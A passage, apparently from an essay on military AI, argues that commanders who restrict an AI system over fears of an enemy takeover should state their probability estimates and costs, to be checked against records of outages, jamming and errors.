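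The objection is most useful as a check on commanders who overstate the danger. Anyone who prefers a cautious plan can justify it by imagining a failure, and if the AI keeps working, nobody can prove that the precaution was unnecessary. Commanders should therefore have to state how likely they think a takeover is and what they would give up by imposing the restriction. The service can compare those estimates with its record of outages, jamming and suspected errors. The record will be of little use in predicting an attack on the AI that an enemy is saving for the first day of a major war, so the estimates will still depend on judgment.
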